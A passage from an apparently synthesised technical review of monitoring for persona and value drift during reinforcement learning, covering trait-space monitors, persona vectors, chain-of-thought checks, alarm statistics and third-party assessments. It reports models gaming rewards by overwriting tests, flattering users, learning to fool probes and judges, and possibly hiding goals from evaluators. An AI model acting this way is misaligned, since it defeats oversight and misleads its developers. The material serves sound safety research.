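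OpenAI published no loss, gradient or entropy curves for either case, so nobody outside the company can check whether the runs were stable. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out that OpenAI gave only high-level summaries of its fixes for GPT-4o and did not arrange independent verification. OpenAI also had not disclosed which benchmarks it used to approve releases.

The evidence for a faulty reward is stronger in the goblin case, because OpenAI compared rollouts directly and tracked the habit during training. Arena, which runs the public voting platform, also saw the rise in its own traffic. But OpenAI didn't report what happens when the same model trains without the Nerdy reward. The drop in mentions in March 2026 doesn't show this either, because it followed the removal of the Nerdy personality from ChatGPT, not a change to the model's training. For GPT-4o, the thumbs reward is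 a plausible main cause, but the update changed several things and OpenAI hasn't separated their effects.

If the rewards caused the flattery, a more stable optimiser would not have prevented it and might have produced it more reliably. OpenAI could test this by training several copies of GPT-4o from the same checkpoint with the old mix of rewards and several with the new one, then testing them all under the same system prompt. If flattery appeared only in copies that had gone through an unstable phase, that would be the first direct evidence from a deployed system that instability can change a model's persona.

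## Which signals reveal a change at a checkpoint

OpenAI's usual monitoring did not catch the flattery or the goblins before they reached users. Developers can look for a change in a checkpoint's character in the logged training metrics, the model's answers to test questions, its internal activations and its written reasoning. Researchers have measured how often some of these signals miss a change or raise a false alarm, but almost all of this work used supervised fine-tuning. Only a few experiments used reinforcement learning, and none tested a signal across an unstable phase.

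### Training metrics

Loss, gradient norm, policy entropy and KL divergence are cheap to record, and they can show that a run is breaking down. They reveal little about character because they measure how much the model has changed, not in what way. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim in half of its answers, and training either raises this share to 70% or lowers it to 30%. Over that choice, the KL divergence from the original model is

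0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.08 nats

in both cases. Entropy also falls by the same amount, from 0.69 to 0.61 nats. Neither number distinguishes a model that has become more flattering from one that has become more honest.

A KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the training prompts, so during training on maths it wouldn't detect a change in how the model gives personal advice. Verma's monitoring toolkit therefore separately measures KL divergence on neutral prompts to catch general drift that the loss and reward don't show, though testers would still have to find out what had changed.

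The loss is especially uninformative in GRPO. The advantages within a group sum to zero, so if every response has equal weight, the reward term of the loss is zero at the start of each batch, whether the model is doing well or badly.

### Test questions

Asking the model questions and grading its answers comes closest to measuring what people care about. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) examined how small a change such tests can detect. Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference, then fine-tuned models on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers and tested them. The test had 30 questions in six wordings for each of two traits, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight.

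The evaluation could detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from variation in the model's own answers, so adding questions helped more than improving the judge. A judge's constant biases also cancel out when the same judge grades a model before and after a change. But an unstable phase could make those biases differ between checkpoints, because judges can mistake garbled text for malice, and the model may produce garbled text only at the later checkpoint.

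A single overall score can hide a change. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, Kaplan found that self-interest and acceptance of oversight shifted but the average didn't. If two of seven traits shift by 10 points and the others stay the same, the average shifts by less than 3.

Reasoning can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of the training data was harmful, and the shift appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same models' answers and internal activations shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide roughly half as much of the shift as real reasoning did. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the models don't seem to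 have been concealing bad intentions.

This could mislead someone studying an unstable run, because reasoning can become much shorter when a run collapses. A tendency that reasoning had kept out of the answers might then appear in them and look like a sudden change of values. This is an inference, since Kaplan didn't study reinforcement learning, but running the earlier checkpoint with reasoning switched off would test it.

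In a small exploratory experiment on two Llama models, activations seemed to reveal a change at much lower shares of bad training data than answers did. When 5% of the medical advice in the training data was bad, activations moved away from those of a model trained on good advice by 28% of the distance they moved when all the advice was bad. At 10%, they moved 45% of that distance. Judges flagged few answers until all the advice was bad, or until half was bad if the questions were better chosen.

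There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the experiment measured only the distance between activations, and two models trained on good advice with different random seeds might show some of the same distance. Second, Kaplan used one of the same Llama models and the same bad medical advice, and found that answers and internal readings moved together as the share of harmful advice rose, so weak test questions may explain much of the gap.

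### Persona vectors

A more specific internal measurement is movement along a trait direction, also called a persona vector. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. To find a vector for sycophancy, for example, researchers give the model some system prompts that tell it to please the user and others that tell it to be accurate even if that means disagreeing. They average the activations over the response tokens for each set of prompts, then subtract one average from the other to get the vector. Projecting the activations from a new response onto this vector gives a single number for how strongly the trait is present.

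According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), Chen and colleagues found such directions for sycophancy, harmful intent and hallucination, though hallucination alone is a poor warning sign of malice. They used the directions to steer models, predict how fine-tuning would shift a trait and flag training data likely to cause unwanted changes.

A trait is narrower than a persona, so the "Assistant Axis" of Lu and colleagues might better measure whether a model still presents its default character. To find the axis, they had models play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and subtracted each model's average activation across the roles from its average when behaving normally. When they pushed activations away from the Assistant end, the models more readily identified as something else, and stronger pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Lu and colleagues used the axis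 to track drift within conversations, but a developer could also project activations from different checkpoints onto it.

### The trait-space monitor

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, June 2026) is the most thorough test of internal signals during training. Its monitor combines seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

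For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite. They paired every prompt with the same 30 questions, such as "Is it ever okay to lie?", which gave 150 activations for each side. They read each activation at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. The direction d is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

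d = (average with the trait − average without it) / length of that difference

They computed the directions once, before fine-tuning, at a layer where adding them changed the model's behaviour strongly without making it incoherent. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations to get h. The drift along a trait is

drift = (h at the checkpoint − h at the start) · d

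where the dot product gives the distance that h has moved along d. They then divided the drift by the length of h at the start, so that models with larger activations wouldn't appear to drift more. If h had a length of 20 at the start and has moved 3 units against the harmlessness direction, the result is −0.15.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts the misalignment rate from the seven drifts. To train one for each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the models and tested their behaviour every ten steps. They used four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths, and a mostly harmless mixture with some compliance with harmful requests. The monitor flags a checkpoint if the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

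The test used three new datasets: number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice, and subtly wrong professional advice. Each combination of model and dataset was run with three random seeds, giving 36 runs and 468 checkpoints. Of these checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, with a measured rate above 6%. Regressors trained on other signals served as a comparison.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
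|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Total size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Training loss detected changes poorly even in supervised fine-tuning, where it is easier to interpret than in GRPO. The comparison didn't include gradient norm, policy entropy or KL divergence.

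The persona vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged 64 of the 251 safe ones, while the seven directions flagged 5. False alarms matter more when danger is rare, and 46% of the checkpoints in this test were dangerous. If 1% were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, about one in three alarms from the seven directions would be real, compared with one in 27 from the persona vector.

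The low error rates depend partly on the regressor. Gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees, did about as well as the random forest on the calibration data, but it flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints on the new datasets. A linear regressor missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. The choice of directions matters even more. The same kind of random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for qualities such as humour, formality and warmth, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions.

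Trait names are not a reliable guide to what has changed, so a lower reading for harmlessness doesn't by itself mean that the model has become more harmful. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless maths moved the activations in the same overall direction as training on bad medical advice did, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The two differed only in how far the activations moved.

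To check that the monitor detects more than how far a model's activations move, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on either reckless or careful answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. In Llama, the careful answers moved the activations 72% as far as the reckless ones, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitors flagged 2 of 216 safe checkpoints and missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones. Four of the misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints.

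### When the monitor fires and where it fails

The monitor usually fires when the behaviour changes. In the 24 runs on the new datasets that became dangerous, it fired at the same checkpoint as the change in 16 cases, earlier in four and later in four, so the median lead was zero. Its main advantage is that it needs no generated answers and no judge. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably early warnings. The 12 runs that stayed safe produced no false alarms, but they all used the number sequences, which barely moved the activations.

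The monitor never fired in tests on models that were already misaligned at the start, probably because it measures drift from the starting model, and a model that stays misaligned drifts very little. Recalibration didn't solve the problem. With the threshold at 15% or lower, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint.

Reinforcement learning usually follows other training that may already have changed the model. A developer can measure what changed during an unstable phase by using the checkpoint before it as the baseline, but has to test separately whether that baseline was sound.

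The monitor also does worse when training differs from the runs used to calibrate it. Drift built up over about 60 steps when training updated only small adapters, but levelled off within ten when it updated all the weights. A monitor calibrated on adapter runs missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints in the full-weight runs. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a random forest trained on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, while one trained on that model's own runs missed 16.4%.

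Calibration also needs enough dangerous examples. When calibrated without any of the harmful advice or extreme sports data, the monitors for three of the four models missed every dangerous checkpoint in the advice runs.

Nobody has tested the monitor on reinforcement learning, and Nghiem and colleagues call it an open question whether the same directions would work there. Calibrating it for unstable runs would require both runs that became misaligned and runs that collapsed without becoming misaligned. Without the second kind, the regressor might predict danger from any large movement of the activations.

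### A disagreement under reinforcement learning

A student project on sycophancy gives some reason to doubt that these results carry over to reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning on flattering text, the model learns to produce that kind of text, whereas in reinforcement learning against a judge it only has to write text that scores well.

The project trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on science questions in which the user states a wrong answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty of up to 1 that a judge set according to how much the response deferred to the user. In two runs with different seeds, the judge's score on 200 new questions fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points out of 100. The projection onto a sycophancy vector rose in both runs by a statistically significant but small amount, about a tenth of the normal spread between answers. The two measures therefore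 conflict on whether the model became more sycophantic.

Running one trained model's answers through the original model produced almost the same rise. The rise therefore came from what the trained model wrote, not from how its changed weights processed the text. A change in wording alone can move a persona vector measured on responses. The trait-space monitor avoids this problem because it measures activations on fixed prompts before the model answers, so only a change in the weights can alter them.

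In another run, the reward also included a penalty based on the vector. The projection fell by more than one standard deviation, but the judge's score didn't change significantly. Training lowered the reading without making the answers less deferential, so a developer who wants to keep using a vector as a check should leave it out of the reward.

This result covers one trait in one small model. Wu and Tang got a different result on coding tasks, where an internal direction for taking shortcuts changed along with their models' cheating. A trait direction can evidently track behaviour in some reinforcement learning runs, but neither experiment shows how often it would miss a change.

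### OpenAI's toxic-persona feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looks for whatever changed most in misaligned models instead of choosing traits in advance. The OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They measured each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and kept the 1,000 features whose activation increased most. They then steered the model with each feature by adding its direction to the activations while the model wrote.

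Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment. Adding any of them made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The researchers limited the strength of these changes so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. The most effective feature, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is linked to morally questionable characters.

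This feature separated the aligned from the misaligned models in the study, even with activations from a single prompt. In some cases it predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before the model's sampled answers showed any. That would make it a better early warning than the trait-space monitor. However, the researchers chose the feature partly because it had increased in misaligned models from the same study, so this test was less demanding than one on entirely new datasets.

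The study also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a "helpful-only" version of it without safety training. A grader rewarded some copies for insecure code or for inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance, and others for accurate answers. Misalignment increased as training to give bad answers continued, and it increased more in the helpful-only version. The reward was only a number, so the model had no harmful text to copy. The researchers suggest that training may have drawn on an idea of misaligned behaviour that the model already had.

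Later checkpoints were also more incoherent, so the researchers reported the latest one with less than 5% incoherent answers and less than 15% under a looser definition of incoherence. This leaves out the part of training when the output was deteriorating, where a link between breakdown and character would appear. They found and tested the features in GPT-4o after supervised fine-tuning, so the o3-mini experiment doesn't show whether the toxic-persona feature would track a change during reinforcement learning.

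The feature may also miss some kinds of bad behaviour. When the researchers trained models to exploit flaws in real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

### A new persona in a board game

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed an abrupt change of persona during reinforcement learning, which they report in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-235B with GRPO to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate over territory. They then ran the transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3, and recorded which of Gemma's features activated. This method needs only the agent's text, so it can be used without access to the agent's activations.

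In a successful run of 25 steps, features for empire and royal titles rose sharply at step 13, as the agent took on an imperial, Napoleon-like persona. Describing this pattern to a language model raised its accuracy at distinguishing early excerpts from late ones by 47 percentage points. The plotted measure adds up activations over a whole game, so it would also rise if the agent wrote more. However, separate checks on keywords and meaning gave consistent results.

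The run's reward kept improving, which suggests that a persona can change quickly in a run that looks healthy. But Yan and colleagues don't report gradients or entropy for this step, so the run may have been less stable than its reward suggests. Playing an emperor also suits the game, and they didn't test whether the agent behaved differently outside it. The run had no KL penalty to keep the model near its original style.

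Yan and colleagues also compared this run with one that stopped improving. The features separated the two runs from step 6, while the runs' rewards diverged only at step 9. Most of the early signal came from one feature, which tracked a skill rather than a trait: whether the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game. The researchers had to train a classifier to tell the two runs apart, so a developer with only one run couldn't use the same method.

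An agent that earned a small reward for each message began to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Someone who checked only the rewarded behaviour would have missed the second habit.

Features that look meaningful do not always help people tell early excerpts from late ones. In a test with 32 volunteers, 7 of 12 descriptions based on groups of features improved their accuracy.

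### Reading the model's reasoning

A reasoning model sometimes writes the name of its new persona in its reasoning. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT there. The models that OpenAI trained on bad answers sometimes wrote about answering as "AntiGPT" or with a "bad boy" persona. An automated grader found such references on far more prompts for models rewarded for bad advice than for models rewarded for good advice.

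Reasoning that doesn't mention a persona or a motive is much weaker evidence. Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested finished models in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* and found that a monitor often missed what had swayed a model's answer when the prompt hadn't told the model to act on it. Research cited by Kaplan shows that such checks can also become less reliable as training proceeds, for instance if the reward penalises reasoning that looks bad.

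### The signals compared

In the last column, "test" means checking whether the signal tracks a change in values, persona or behaviour. Routine use in monitoring does not count as a test.

| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses | Tested on reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient norm | A run that is breaking down | Changes of character in a run that looks smooth | Not as a test of values |
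| Policy entropy | A loss of variety | Whether the most common answer has changed | Not as a test of values |
| KL divergence on neutral prompts | Drift outside the training tasks | Whether the drift is good or bad | Not as a test of values |
| Test questions | Changes of a few percentage points in the traits they cover | Other traits, and drift that reasoning keeps out of the answers | Yes, including the experiments on cheating and on o3-mini |
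| One persona vector | Most dangerous checkpoints in fine-tuning, with many false alarms | Changes in other traits | Yes, in a small project where it disagreed with a judge |
| Trait-space monitor | Nearly all dangerous checkpoints in fine-tuning similar to its calibration runs | Models that start misaligned, and about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when all weights change | No |
| Toxic-persona feature | Broad misalignment in fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o | Possibly changes that don't involve malice, such as flattery | No |
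| Features of transcripts | Sudden changes in style or tactics | Anything the model doesn't write down | Yes, on two Diplomacy runs |
| Written reasoning | Personas and motives that the model states | Influences that the model doesn't mention | Yes, on o3-mini and in the experiments on cheating |

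## How to schedule checks and respond to an alarm

No study has tested a schedule of character checks on an unstable run, so any plan is a proposal based on separate measurements. Test questions show what kind of change took place, which training metrics don't, but they take time and need a judge. Training metrics take almost no effort to collect, so it seems reasonable to look at them at every checkpoint, and to run the test questions at fixed intervals and whenever a metric changes sharply.

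| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| Every checkpoint | Reward, entropy, gradient norm, response length, KL divergence on neutral prompts, trait directions read on fixed prompts |
| Fixed intervals, whatever the metrics show | The same 200 test prompts with the same judge, plus a count of unreadable answers |
| After a sharp move in entropy, KL divergence or reward | The same 200 prompts at the checkpoints on either side, then again with hostile system prompts and with reasoning switched off |

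What counts as sharp is a matter of judgement. As rules of thumb, *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) suggests investigating when the average response length has changed by more than 30% since before reinforcement learning, or when the clip affects more than 30% of tokens. The length rule would have caught the run in *LLMZero*, where responses grew by 40% as the KL term spiked. But it would also flag a healthy model that is learning to reason at length, so comparing length with the previous 50 steps instead would probably raise fewer false alarms. Watching one metric isn't enough, because in the failing vLLM run, KL estimates looked healthy for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

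### Testing in calm phases

If a team tests only after spikes, every change it finds will follow a spike, even if instability doesn't cause the changes. Suppose a run contains ten shifts in values at random times, and unstable phases take up a tenth of the run. On average, one shift will fall in an unstable phase, and the team will find that one and miss the other nine. Tests in calm phases can catch the others. They also measure the normal rate of bad answers, which the team needs to set a sensible alarm threshold.

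### Checkpoint spacing

How often to save the model and how often to test it are separate decisions. Saves should be frequent enough to capture the fastest changes. In Prime Intellect's runs, a hidden word went from appearing in almost no texts to appearing in half of them in about 20 steps, and in *R³L* the two warning signs were about ten steps apart. Saving a copy every five steps would be frequent enough to show both.

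In a run of 5,000 steps with 256 rollouts per step, testing every 50 steps with 200 prompts means 100 tests and 20,000 answers, equal to 1.6% of the rollouts generated in training. Storage is the larger problem. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16-bit precision, so saving a copy every five steps would take 14 TB. For a trillion parameters, it would take 2,000 TB. A developer of a large model could keep the closely spaced copies only until the next test and delete them if it shows no shift. The weights are enough for testing, but restarting a run also requires the optimiser's running averages, which often take up several times as much space as the weights.

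### An alarm for sudden changes

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are normally misaligned, so a test with 200 prompts finds two misaligned answers on average. The team sets an alarm to go off at seven or more.

| True rate of bad answers | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one test sets off the alarm | 0.43% | 11% | 39% | 88% |

Over 100 checkpoints with no real change, the team should expect 0.43 false alarms, with a 35% chance of at least one. If it tracks five traits with an alarm for each, it should expect about two false alarms. Raising the threshold to eight cuts the expected number for one trait to 0.1, but the chance of catching a rise to 5% falls to 79%.

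These figures come from the binomial distribution and assume that the normal rate is known and steady. If the true rate is 2%, the same alarm will go off about 11 times in 100 checkpoints. A single early test can't rule that out, because two bad answers in 200 are consistent with rates from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Pooling 20 tests from a stable period narrows the range to roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. Harmless variation between checkpoints would also make false alarms more common than the table shows.

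The alarm should use the percentage of all 200 answers that are bad. If it used the percentage of readable answers, garbled harmless answers could set it off by shrinking the total. The number of unreadable answers needs a separate alarm.

### A cumulative sum for slow drift

This alarm is poor at catching a rise from 1% to 2%. A single test that did so as reliably as the current one catches a rise to 5% would need about 2,000 prompts. A cheaper option is the cumulative-sum test, a method from industrial quality control that adds up small excesses over successive tests:

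S after this test = max(0, S after the last test + x − k)

where x is the number of bad answers and S starts at zero. The constant k lies between the normal count and the count the team wants to detect. For counts of 2 and 4, the usual formula gives (4 − 2) / ln(4 / 2) = 2.9, or about 3. The alarm goes off when S reaches a limit h, here 7. An ordinary test subtracts more than it adds, and the maximum keeps S from going below zero, so a long good stretch can't cancel out a later rise.

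| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers (x) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Cumulative sum (S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

No test here reaches seven bad answers, but the sum sets off an alarm at test 9. The sum was last at zero at test 4, which gives an estimate of when the rise began.

If the true rate stays at 1%, the sum gives a false alarm about once in 950 tests, compared with once in 233 for the single-test alarm. If the rate doubles to 2%, the sum takes an average of about seven tests to react and the single-test alarm about nine. At one test every 50 steps, seven tests take 350 steps, so a team worried about slow drift in a short run has to test more often. The single-test alarm is better for a jump to 5%, because a sum that stands at zero goes off on the first test after the jump only if that test has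 at least ten bad answers, which happens 55% of the time. Both alarms use the same answers, so running them together requires no extra sampling.

### Responding to an alarm

The easiest response to an alarm is to repeat the test on the same checkpoint with fresh answers. Suppose a real rise in bad answers to 5% begins at one test in 200. About half of all alarms would then be false, but if a second test also finds seven or more bad answers, the chance that the rise is real exceeds 99%. Repeating the test removes sampling noise but not the judge's mistakes, so someone should also read the flagged answers and check how many of the other answers are unreadable and whether their length has changed. If much of the output is broken but the run recovers, the team should test again at a later checkpoint.

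If the rise is real and the answers are readable, the next step is to find when it happened. With tests every 50 steps and checkpoints saved every five, there are nine untested checkpoints between tests. Testing the middle one, then repeating this with whichever half contains the change, finds the right five-step interval in at most four tests. These tests should use more than 200 prompts, because a checkpoint with a true bad-answer rate of 5% still passes the 200-prompt test 12% of the time. With 500 prompts and a cut-off at 13 bad answers, a checkpoint with a true rate of 1% or 5% is misclassified less than 1% of the time. If the behaviour comes and goes, as cheating did in the UK AI Security Institute's long runs, this search fails and the team has to test all nine checkpoints.

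The team can then compare the date of the change with the logged metrics. If the change began before the spike, the spike didn't cause it. If it began afterwards, other runs of the same recipe with different seeds may show whether spikes and such changes usually occur together. If there are no such runs, the team can create them by restarting training several times, with and without stabilisation, from the last checkpoint that passed its checks. Those checks should include hostile prompts, since Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped Qwen model passed only the ordinary test.

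| Shift returns without stabilisation | Shift returns with stabilisation | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The reward, the data or something else that the branches share |
| Yes | No | The instability, or something else that the stabilising method changed |
| No | No | Chance in the original run |
| No | Yes | Chance, or a side effect of the stabilising method |

If a mismatch between the generating and training programs caused the instability, matching them would be the best stabiliser for this purpose, because it doesn't change the reward or the learning rate. One restart with stabilisation and one without is weak evidence. With two of each, even the most lopsided result, where both unstabilised restarts shift and neither stabilised one does, would arise by chance one time in six. With five of each, the equivalent result would arise by chance one time in 252.

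The team can audit the reward at the same time. It can compare rollouts with and without the new behaviour, as OpenAI did for the goblins, to find which reward component favours it, and then run another branch without that component.

### When the response becomes a form of training

A developer who finds a faulty grader can fix it and branch the run from a point before the trouble, or keep the run and add training data to overwrite the behaviour. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) accepts that either response can be reasonable on its own, but warns that a long series of them is itself an optimisation process. For example, repeatedly adding nicer-looking reasoning to the training data after seeing alarming reasoning becomes hard to distinguish from training directly against the model's written reasoning.

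Restarts carry the same risk. Suppose the reward is at fault and every branch ends up with 5% bad answers. Each branch still has a 12% chance of passing the alarm test, so after five restarts there is a 48% chance that at least one has passed. A team that keeps restarting until a branch passes may therefore continue with one that is still faulty. It should hold back a separate set of prompts that it doesn't use to choose which branch continues.

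### Using a monitor's score as reward

A further step is to put a monitor's score into the reward, so that the model learns not to set it off. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda measured the drawbacks of doing this. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three settings, each with a loophole: the model could overwrite the tests for coding problems, agree with patients' wrong guesses about their diagnosis, or pad biographies with invented facts. Each experiment used ten seeds.

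One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, and the other was a larger language model acting as a judge. When Wong and colleagues simply subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever either monitor raised an alarm, most coding runs still ended with the model cheating.

The models had learned to evade the monitors. With the judge as the monitor, cheating answers more often included reassuring text. The share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. With the probe as the monitor, the model first cheated in ways the probe had never detected, and then its activations shifted too. To measure this shift, the researchers ran the same text through the original and trained models and compared the probe's scores. If a cheating answer scores 0.9 on the original model's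 activations and 0.6 on the trained model's, the drift is −0.3. A developer who uses a probe for monitoring could run this comparison at every checkpoint.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it held up during training. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were right only 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. This is because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. Four judges scored about equally before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it.

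Wong and colleagues also varied how strongly the monitor acted on the coding model.

| Design | What happens to a suspicious rollout | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive penalty | It loses reward in proportion to the monitor's score | Suppressed more cheating, but at double weight 40% of runs broke down and gave only wrong answers |
| Thresholded penalty | It loses a fixed amount if the score passes a limit | At low weight the models cheated anyway; stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but carried more risk of evasion |
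| Screening | The software drops it from the training data | With a probe, no drift in activations, though some runs still cheated; with a judge, no benefit |

The runs that broke down matter most here, because in them the attempt to control behaviour damaged the run itself.

Careful design did reduce sycophancy in the medical setting. A lower alarm threshold and easier problems, combined with either probe screening or a stronger judge, cut it by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole. In the biography setting, a similarly improved judge cut invention by 86 points, but the probe cut it by only 9. The study covers one small model that answered without written reasoning, and Wong and colleagues found no method that fully stopped reward hacking without some loss of performance.

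A model trained against one judge also learned to evade judges that were not part of the reward, which is the most worrying result for a monitoring plan. On three seeds, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and three judges not used in training lost 30% to 34%. Keeping a second judge in reserve is therefore only a partial safeguard. A developer who needs an independent reading after an unstable phase is better off leaving every monitor out of the reward.

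The same concern applies to a model's written reasoning. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but it expects that enough of this grading would cause one, and it still aims to avoid it.

### What developers and outside assessors test

Most published testing by outsiders takes place near the end of a training run. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarizes the tests its evaluators ran for the system cards that developers publish with new models. In 2026 they tested near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, compared a representative final checkpoint of GPT-5.5 with previous ones, and compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints. They also had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. It falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6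 Sol, but its output mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because of these mentions and the short testing period. None of the summaries includes the spacing of the checkpoints or the stability of the training runs.

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR does not list any checkpoints from earlier in training among what it received.

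Developers see more than this internally. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial auditing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed, and built new tests from the failures.

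Apollo's July proposal would let outsiders examine the whole run. Its argument is that a model might pursue goals of its own visibly for part of the training and then learn to hide them, so that only intermediate checkpoints show the problem. Apollo Research is "very uncertain" about this but thinks it likely. It also has a stake in the outcome, since it intends to carry out such assessments itself. The proposal has three levels of access:

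- In checkpoint evaluations, the assessor tests intermediate checkpoints directly, or the developer runs the assessor's tests and returns the results.
- In data inspections, the assessor examines training data, environments and rollouts. A pilot could cover only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.
- In process reviews, the developer records each intervention and what prompted it, such as an instability or a failed test.

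The two narrowest requests are for data between neighbouring checkpoints and a log of interventions. Together, they would give an outsider much of what they need to judge whether an unstable phase changed a model. Assessors could work while training continues, so Apollo doesn't expect them to delay releases.

Parts of this are now happening. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by four outside groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls. One of the team's four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to do so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which give Apollo selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions.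 METR will sample checkpoints and rollouts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within the agreed access.

The restrictions may limit what the public learns. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a parallel six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests in which Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers worried the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.
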